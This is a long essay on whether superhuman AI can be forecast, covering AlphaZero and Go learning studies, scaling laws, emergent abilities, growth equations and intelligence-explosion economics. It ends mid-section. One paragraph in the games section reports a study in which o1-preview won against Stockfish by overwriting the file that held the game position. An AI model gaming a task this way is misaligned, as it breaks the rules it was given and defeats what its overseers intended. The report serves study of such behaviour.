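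The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes when it processes a position. To find one, they took a line of play AlphaZero preferred and a worse line it had rejected. They looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected one at every step, using as few activations as possible. Such a direction may represent something AlphaZero played for, such as more space for its pieces, or something it played to avoid.

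Many of the directions were useless or represented ideas people already had, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, for each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

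Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts tested, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

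In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage, but the sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

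These results partly support Hanson, since they suggest that people can learn ideas that came from a superhuman system and that human players had not used. But the study tested only four grandmasters, and it had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles. The four may have improved because the first round taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

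Because of the filtering, the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had been able to learn quickly, so the experiment didn't test whether people could learn the others. Many of those were probably not worth learning, but some may have been valuable and too complicated to teach. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than explanations. The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts in words but warned that their descriptions might not capture everything. Hanson's claim was about explaining concepts to "us", and nearly everyone else may be unable to learn a concept that a world champion can partly learn from examples.

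### How Go players learned from machines

Go provides evidence from many more people. AlphaGo's match in March 2016 showed players what a superhuman program does, but not why. In October 2017, programmers released Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone could use to analyze any position. It displayed each side's estimated chance of winning and its predicted replies to every move.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses the interval between AlphaGo's match and Leela Zero's release to compare learning from a stronger system's moves with learning from its calculations. It analyses 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. For each move, it uses Leela Zero to calculate how much the player's chance of winning would have risen with the program's choice. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points per move.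 It hardly changed after AlphaGo's match, but fell markedly after Leela Zero's release. The professionals had learned very little from seeing a stronger system's moves, and began to learn once they could examine its calculations.

The before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but players doing military service provide a check. According to *Computers and chess masters*, they had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues did. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar result across 749,190 professional moves, with the largest gains early in the game.

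However, players made little progress in the part of the game they understood least, even with a superhuman program to learn from at any hour. In the Korean data, they improved mostly in the first 50 moves and showed no improvement between moves 51 and 140, where the professionals were losing the most ground to the program. Openings resemble one another from game to game, so a lesson from one applies to the next, but the fighting in the middle of the board is far more varied.

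Players might also have memorised the program's openings without understanding them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this by using KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the 60% that did not. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help, and after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the data.

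The players also became better at inventing moves. Before superhuman programs, a move that took a game into new territory reduced the chance of winning by an average of 0.61 percentage points compared with other moves. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points. This suggests that players had learned some general principles, though the study can't prove it. KataGo learned in much the same way as the programs that the professionals had studied, so part of the measured improvement may come from players choosing the kinds of moves that KataGo rates more highly.

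Learning from a stronger mind also makes it somewhat easier to predict. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and a program similar to AlphaGo Zero choose the same move. A professional who predicts that a program will play the move she would choose is therefore right more often than her teachers would have been. This fits Chislenko's idea of a horizon that moves with the observer, but the horizon moved only after the programs existed, and mainly because their makers let people examine the programs' reasoning. If a superintelligence did not reveal its reasoning, people would be in the position of Go players in 2016, who had little to study besides AlphaGo's moves.

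### Forecasting a model before training it

Developers of language models face a different forecasting problem. They want to know how capable a new system will be before they spend heavily on training it, but they can study only weaker systems.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average, and is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), data or computing. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

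OpenAI used such a curve to predict the loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where C is the amount of computing used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing one added. Suppose that c is 1.5 and that three small runs, each with ten times the computing of the one before, have losses of 2.5, 2.3 and 2.14. The part above 1.5 is 1, then 0.8, then 0.64, so it shrinks by a fifth at each step. Four more steps would reduce it to about 0.26. A researcher could therefore predict a loss of 1.76 for a run 10,000 times larger than any she had tried.

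According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using runs with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the result matched closely. OpenAI published the prediction only after it had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than one made public in advance. Still, OpenAI had used weaker systems to accurately predict a property of a stronger one that did not yet exist.

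These curves show no visible break at human level. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, asked people to guess the next token in ordinary text and found that even fairly small language models did better. The loss measures performance on this same task, and it kept falling smoothly after models passed human level. If there were a threshold at that level, it should have interrupted the curve. However, this is only one narrow task, and being superhuman at it gave the small models very little power.

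### The dispute over sudden abilities

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add numbers, write working programs or help someone make a weapon, and these abilities don't always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and accuracy rose steeply from that size on.

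In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that researchers create many of these jumps by their choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

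When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. In a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

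This reply explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even under smooth metrics. The harsh metric is also often the one that matters, as when a bank uses a program to transfer money and nine correct digits out of ten are no use.

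A forecaster could predict p and convert it into the score she cares about, but the conversion magnifies small errors. If she expects p to be 90%, give or take 3 points, the score for a ten-digit answer could be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

Attempts to predict specific abilities have had mixed success. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. Most of these predictions were good, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It also tested whether GPT-4 could judge if a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had previously done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got every question right.

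Bhagia and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute used for two larger ones. They used the small models to predict the larger models' loss on each task, and then used that loss to predict accuracy. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both larger models, but on four others the average error was 6.9 points. Schaeffer and colleagues identified one cause of such errors in a 2025 conference paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability it gives to the listed wrong answers as well as to the right one, and the probability of those wrong answers can rise or fall with scale.

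Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined published results and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely change the trend.

Rare behaviour needs a different method, because a model may do something dangerous once in a million requests and never in a test of a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce the behaviour, even if it hadn't done so. It then used the highest of these probabilities to estimate the highest probability among far more requests. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as had been tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry.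 The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so it could miss a new kind of misuse.

Developers can therefore predict a new model's average improvement much better than its particular abilities. This supports the weak unpredictability claim more than the strong one. It also shows that forecasts can fail at any level of ability, since many of the unexpected jumps occurred in models that were far worse than people at most tasks.

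### Why games are an easy case

Shin, Kim and Kim chose Go partly because its goal is well defined and a database records the players' actions. Those features also make a game unusually favourable to a forecaster, who knows the player's goal and every legal move in advance. A program's choice of move can surprise her, but she already knew the move was possible. Outside games, a stronger mind may succeed by doing something no one had realised was possible.

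Elo ratings also depend on repetition. They are useful because players compete many times under the same rules, and losing does them no serious harm. A conflict between a superintelligence and human civilisation might happen only once, with no earlier results from which to calculate a rating. Forecasts of language models' performance also depend on tests that someone has already written. A developer can predict a future model's score on a programming test without knowing what people, or the model itself, will do with the skill.

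Games also make it easier to learn from a superhuman system. A Go player who doubts a program's advice can play out the position and count the territory within an hour. If a machine recommended a change to a country's constitution, people might wait decades for the result and still disagree about whether the advice was good.

A chess player with access to the computer running the game isn't limited to legal moves. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told several language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish and gave them this kind of access. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview overwrote the file that stored the position so that Stockfish was hopelessly behind. A forecaster with accurate chess ratings would have predicted a certain win for Stockfish.

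## Growth data and growth models

According to Ulam, von Neumann thought that ever faster technological progress would make human affairs unrecognisable. People can check this idea against historical growth data. Some of the equations that fit the data give infinite values at a specific date.

### Three curves from one equation

Let Y be the size of something that grows, such as a population, an economy or the ability of an AI system. One family of growth equations is

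dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The left side is the amount Y gains per year. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant. If b is positive, the rate rises as Y gets larger, and if b is negative, it falls.

Suppose Y starts at 1 and a is 0.02, so growth begins at 2% a year. If b is zero, growth is exponential and Y = e^(0.02t). Otherwise, the solution is Y = (1 − abt)^(−1/b). For b = 0.5, this becomes 1/(1 − t/100)^2, which is infinite at t = 100. For b = −0.5, it becomes (1 + t/100)^2.

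| Year | b = 0.5 | b = 0 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 90 | 100 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 3.96 |
| 100 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

The curve for b = 0.5 has a finite-time singularity. Its first doubling takes 29 years, and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

After ten years, the largest and smallest values in the table differ by only 2%. Many economic statistics have larger errors, so a decade of data may not be enough to tell which curve an economy is on. The date of the singularity, 1/(ab), is also sensitive to b. It is year 125 if b is 0.4 and year 83 if b is 0.6.

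No population or economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing Y at some time before year 100. Another equation could still describe Y after that. The formula gives an exact value for every date before year 100, so the approach to the singularity isn't mysterious either. The equation alone is therefore no reason to think that the future becomes unknowable at year 100.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

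In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that most animals compete when they are crowded, which slows their growth, whereas people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their model in the form used above, with b close to 1. Their best fit was

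N = 179 billion/T^0.99

where N is the population and T is the number of years left until 13 November 2026. Population doubles whenever about half of the remaining time has passed, and becomes infinite when none is left. People would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death".

Von Foerster didn't take this literally. TIME (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to population growth, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. Still, the equation predicted population well for longer than one might expect.

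| Middle of year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For November 2025, a year before the predicted date, the equation gave a world population of 179 billion. The actual population in late 2026 was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

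Accounts differ slightly on when population fell behind von Foerster's prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says it began to lag around 1993, while Willms says it was still ahead of schedule in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the change around 2000, by which time the gap was easy to see on a graph.

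But the cause goes back thirty years further. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told DeGeurin that population growth peaked in the early 1960s. The equation required a growth rate of 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate reached just over 2% and then declined. Because the growth rate had earlier been higher than the equation required, population stayed above the predicted total for decades. Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Science* includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). By 1987 the growth rate had been falling for about twenty years, but the equation would still have seemed to work to anyone who watched only the total.

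The growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). For most of history, more people produced more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food allowed more children to survive. Alexander argued in *1960* (2019) that this loop broke when population growth slowed, and that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers.

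Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of 5.5 years. That margin measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation continued to hold, and did not account for the chance that people would change their behaviour. *End of the world in 2026?* found that a curve ending around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, so the date was less certain than it looked.

Population remained one of the easier things to forecast after the equation failed. The United Nations expects it to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to about 10.2 billion by the end of the century, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). The later figures could be well off, since nobody knows how many children people not yet born will want. But demographers can do much better than guess, because nearly everyone who will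 be over 20 in 2046 is already alive.

### Past accelerations of the whole economy

Economic output could in principle keep accelerating after population stops, if machines take over the work. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson described economic history as a series of exponential growth modes, each with its own doubling time. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed and every 15 years once they had industry. Growth became about 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

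Each of Hanson's growth modes is an ordinary exponential, so none has a singularity. His pattern rests on only two transitions, the figures for the hunting era are rough guesses, and no mechanism in it requires a third jump. Hanson called the evidence weak when he first proposed such a jump in 2000. The pattern is therefore a better reason to take very fast growth seriously than to expect it at a particular time.

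David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve instead. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds random shocks to an equation like the one above, so it produces a range of possible histories. He fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median history, output becomes infinite in 2047.

Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and might rise or collapse dramatically, not as a literal forecast. He also noted that the economy had grown more slowly and steadily over the previous fifty years than his model implied. Without random shocks, a curve with b = 0.5 that becomes infinite in 2047 implies growth of about 9.5% a year in 2026, but actual growth in the mid-2020s was around 3%. The fit to earlier centuries is also less impressive than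 it looks, because nobody recorded world output for most of that time. Economists estimate it largely from population, so Roodman's curve partly repeats the pattern that von Foerster found.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming growth explosion in recent data. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for labour, productivity growth should accelerate and the owners of machines should receive a rising share of income. Most of his tests were negative. The trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that they would take about a century to reach it.

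Nordhaus's data predate coding agents, but the change he looked for had still not reached most firms by 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption can explain part of this, so the survey is weak evidence about AI's eventual effects. Nordhaus's tests are similarly limited, because they can detect an acceleration that builds up over decades but not one that begins suddenly when machines master some essential task.

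### Fast tasks and slow ones

How much the economy gains from better machines depends on how well their work can replace other work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is high, plenty of one thing easily makes up for a shortage of another, as with coal and gas in power stations. When it is low, the shortage still limits output, as when a builder has unlimited bricks but can't finish a house without wiring.

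Suppose that an economy has two equally important tasks, performed in amounts X₁ and X₂, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

If both amounts are 1, output is 1. If machines make the first task ten times as productive, output rises only to 1.82, and at a hundred times it rises to 1.98. Even unlimited progress on the first task would bring output only to 2, because the second task is a bottleneck. The same is true if each half consists of many equally important tasks.

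The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold improvement in the first task would multiply output by 30, and further improvement could raise it without limit. Even with a bottleneck, growth can be enormous if machines perform a large enough share of the tasks. At the original elasticity of 0.5, unlimited progress on 90% of the tasks would multiply output by ten, and on 99% by a hundred.

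Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on the tasks people do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Farming productivity, for example, rose enormously, but rich countries now spend only a small part of their income on food, so doubling harvests again would add little to output. In their model, steady automation can produce steady growth, because each newly automated task makes the remaining human tasks more important. But if machines could do every task, including research, no human bottleneck would remain, and growth could accelerate without limit or even become infinite in finite time.

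Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later quantified the slow case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) by fitting a model with an elasticity below one to past automation in the American economy. In their model, automation sped up growth only gradually. Output was 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. These figures depend on the assumption that machines will take over tasks in roughly the way they did before, a pattern that an AI system able to learn any job would break.

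Bottlenecks can make the future easier to predict. If a new drug needs five years of trials that nobody can shorten, it will take at least five years to reach patients, even if a superintelligence designs it in an afternoon. The forecast fails if the superintelligence finds a way to do without the trials, so a forecaster has to know which tasks will stay slow as well as which are slow now.

### Does self-improvement run down?

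An intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop within AI research. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such a loop is unlikely to accelerate for long. He doubts that human-level AI systems would improve themselves fast enough, and for long enough, to become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but he doesn't claim that human-level systems are impossible. Because such growth would be so unusual, he thinks its defenders need extraordinary evidence.

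Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as at the start. Thorstad says AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it.

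He also expects bottlenecks within AI research. If engineers can speed up only the parts of a program that take up nine-tenths of its running time, the program can become at most ten times faster. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Physical limits also rule out some improvements, since transistors can't keep shrinking once they approach the size of atoms.

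Diminishing returns alone don't rule out accelerating progress, however, because the number and quality of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considered this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They defined r as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the speed of their work. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the research now goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 89% as long, and progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

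In the earlier equation, b equals 1 − 1/r. The loop accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. If r is 2, it would take less than two years, and if r is 0.9, it would never happen. Estimates of r come from patchy data on how algorithms improved while people did the research, and plausible values fall both above and below 1.

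Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers applies here too. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the difference between what Turing designed and what an average person could. Thorstad replied that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about growth over many later rounds. A value of r estimated from the past decade likewise measures only that period, and r could fall as software approaches its limits.

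Davidson and Tom Houlden built such a fall into *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a later Forethought paper. They guessed there was a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend heavily on judgement, but even ten years of progress in one is far from infinite. Thorstad could accept several years of very fast progress and still reject the singularity hypothesis as he defines it. But ten years of progress would be a drastic change for a government with one year to respond, whether or not that pace continued.

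One of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks. He points out that exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in performance, citing Elo ratings in chess and Go as one example. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, since each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of winning grow exponentially. Whether intelligence grows fast or slowly can depend on the units, and there are no agreed units for intelligence. It is more useful to ask how much research speeds up when AI systems improve.

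### Measuring the loop in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer that question. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which writers use in conflicting senses.

Algorithmic efficiency here means the inverse of the computing that developers need to reach a given level of ability. When efficiency rises by 1%, its growth rate rises if new improvements then arrive more than 1% faster, and falls if they arrive less than 1% faster. The percentage by which improvements speed up is 1 + b in the earlier equation. It combines two effects: past discoveries change the difficulty of the next ones, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which helps with research.

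They quantify the second effect with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

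The actual effect appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, a program that can write and edit code by itself. Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that they worked about four times as fast with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required more than a ninefold gain.

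This comparison is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research. On the other hand, the 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough. The gain per point has probably also been rising. Two of the same researchers wrote in a July 2026 research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

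Evidence from AI companies shows that their researchers rely on AI much more than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that the code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do next in AI research, compared with 50% for models from 2025. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

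Anthropic also published a direct measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. None of the company figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. An engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and spending on agents is a cost, not a measure of progress.

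The work that agents can do may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low apples in a harvest. The first hours with the robot are very productive, but the high apples remain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. If a piece of software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can make it at most twice as fast. If training a model requires two processes in sequence and AI speeds up only one, the other limits the total speedup, like the slow task in the two-task economy.

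Progress can also be fast without a strong feedback loop. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, which would improve models even if AI gave no help with research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from a strong loop with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Each small improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI if the number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress but does not move the number across 1.

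The loop need not become self-amplifying at any particular level of ability. Systems worse than people at most things could make it self-amplifying if they were good enough at AI research, while a superhuman system might not if experiments took too long. There could therefore be a threshold for growth without the threshold at human-level intelligence that the strong unpredictability claim requires.

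### Speed and the prediction horizon

A bank account that pays 20% interest is no harder to predict than one that pays 2%, because the difficulty depends on how well the forecaster knows the rate. Suppose she knows an economy's growth rate to within a tenth of its value, and considers a forecast useless once it may be wrong by a factor of two. At a growth rate of 2%, her error accumulates at 0.2% a year, and her prediction horizon is about 350 years. At 20% it is 35 years, and at 200% it is 3.5 years. But the economy doubles ten times before the horizon in every case, so she can foresee the same amount of growth even though it happens sooner.

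If she knew every growth rate to within 0.2 percentage points, her horizon would be 350 years at all three speeds. So fast growth shortens the horizon only when uncertainty about the rate increases with the rate, which seems likely for an economy growing faster than any in history.

Accelerating growth also makes prediction harder, because a small error in the estimated date of a singularity matters more as the date approaches. Von Foerster's date has a margin of error of 5.5 years. When fifty years remain, that margin changes the population his equation predicts by only about 12%. When six years remain, it allows anything from 16 billion to more than 350 billion people.

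Slow growth doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Someone in 1700 who assumed output would keep doubling every 900 years would have expected it to grow by about 26% by 2000, but it grew roughly a hundredfold. The forecast failed because people found a new way to produce things.

How many years ahead a forecast reaches still matters to anyone who has to act. If output doubled every month, as Hanson's pattern allows, ten doublings would take less than a year. The forecaster in this example could see as many doublings ahead as before, but a government that needed two years to pass a law would be writing it for an economy she couldn't describe.

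Faster growth would also reach physical limits sooner. The thirteen doublings of energy use that would overheat the planet would take almost two centuries at one doubling every 15 years, but only 13 months at one a month. A forecaster could therefore be confident that monthly doubling would either end within about a year or make the Earth uninhabitable.

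## The gradual view and the uneven abilities of machines

On the gradual view, machines will overtake people one task at a time, with no single event to set off a sudden change, so the economy will not start doubling every month. The view combines several claims, and a person can accept some without the others. Intelligence may have many dimensions, so that no single line separates lesser minds from greater ones. Human-level intelligence may not be a special point on any scale. Institutions may be slow to use machines' abilities, and the gaps in those abilities may last for decades or even centuries.

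### No single line to cross

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. Nobody can, because each is good at different things. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected machines to surpass us in many ways, but he thought no single machine would do everything better than we do. He compared this with physical work, where after two centuries of industry machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

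If intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, there is no single point where machines pass us. But we can sometimes compare minds even when they differ in many abilities. Suppose we score minds on memory, reasoning and social skill. To rank a mind with scores of 9, 4 and 6 against one with 5, 8 and 6, we have to decide how much each ability matters. A mind with 9, 9 and 9 is better than both, whatever we decide. So the comparison between people and machines is unclear only while people keep a lead in some ability, and Kelly needs a reason to think they always will.

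His reason came from engineering, where no design can be best in every respect. He argued that a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at their specialities. That is true of designs with the same resources. A racing bicycle is faster than a cargo bicycle but carries less, while a lorry, which has far more power, is faster and carries more than either. A large data centre uses millions of times as much power as a brain, and it can run a chess program, a theorem prover and a language model that calls on the other two when needed. Kelly might call this a society of minds rather than a single superhuman mind, but the distinction would matter little to anyone competing with it.

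Kelly ended by saying that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero. But his argument makes one common idea implausible: that a machine will move up a single scale of intelligence, past a mouse and a person of low intelligence, and then overtake Einstein at everything at about the same time.

### Whether human level is special

Walsh argued that even if machines do climb a scale of intelligence, reaching human level should not set off runaway growth. The scale runs from the cockroach through the mouse to the human, and people vary widely. Anyone who expects runaway growth to begin at human level has to say whether this means the level of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we had thought, and Walsh expected AI to show the same about our intelligence. He allowed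 that there might be a tipping point at some other level.

The history of computer chess supports the gradual view. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces Felten's observation that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years. The ratings kept rising at the same rate as they passed the level of the world champion.

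However, that level was special for the champion. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year. When it is 400 points weaker than the champion, he can expect 91% of the points in a match. Eight years later he can expect half, and after another eight years 9%. The results hardly change in the decades before and after, so a steady rise in ability produces a fairly quick change in who wins. An employer who hires whichever is better, a person or a machine, might switch over a similarly short period. Reaching human level can therefore change what people do with machines even if the machines keep improving as before.

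Walsh's other main argument was that doing a task well differs from improving the way one learns to do it. Programs became better at recognising speech, but it was people who slowly improved deep learning, the method behind them. This was true of the systems he knew. But language models, unlike speech recognisers, can write software, including software for training their successors, so Walsh's distinction no longer separates what machines do from what AI researchers do as cleanly as it did.

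### Slow institutions

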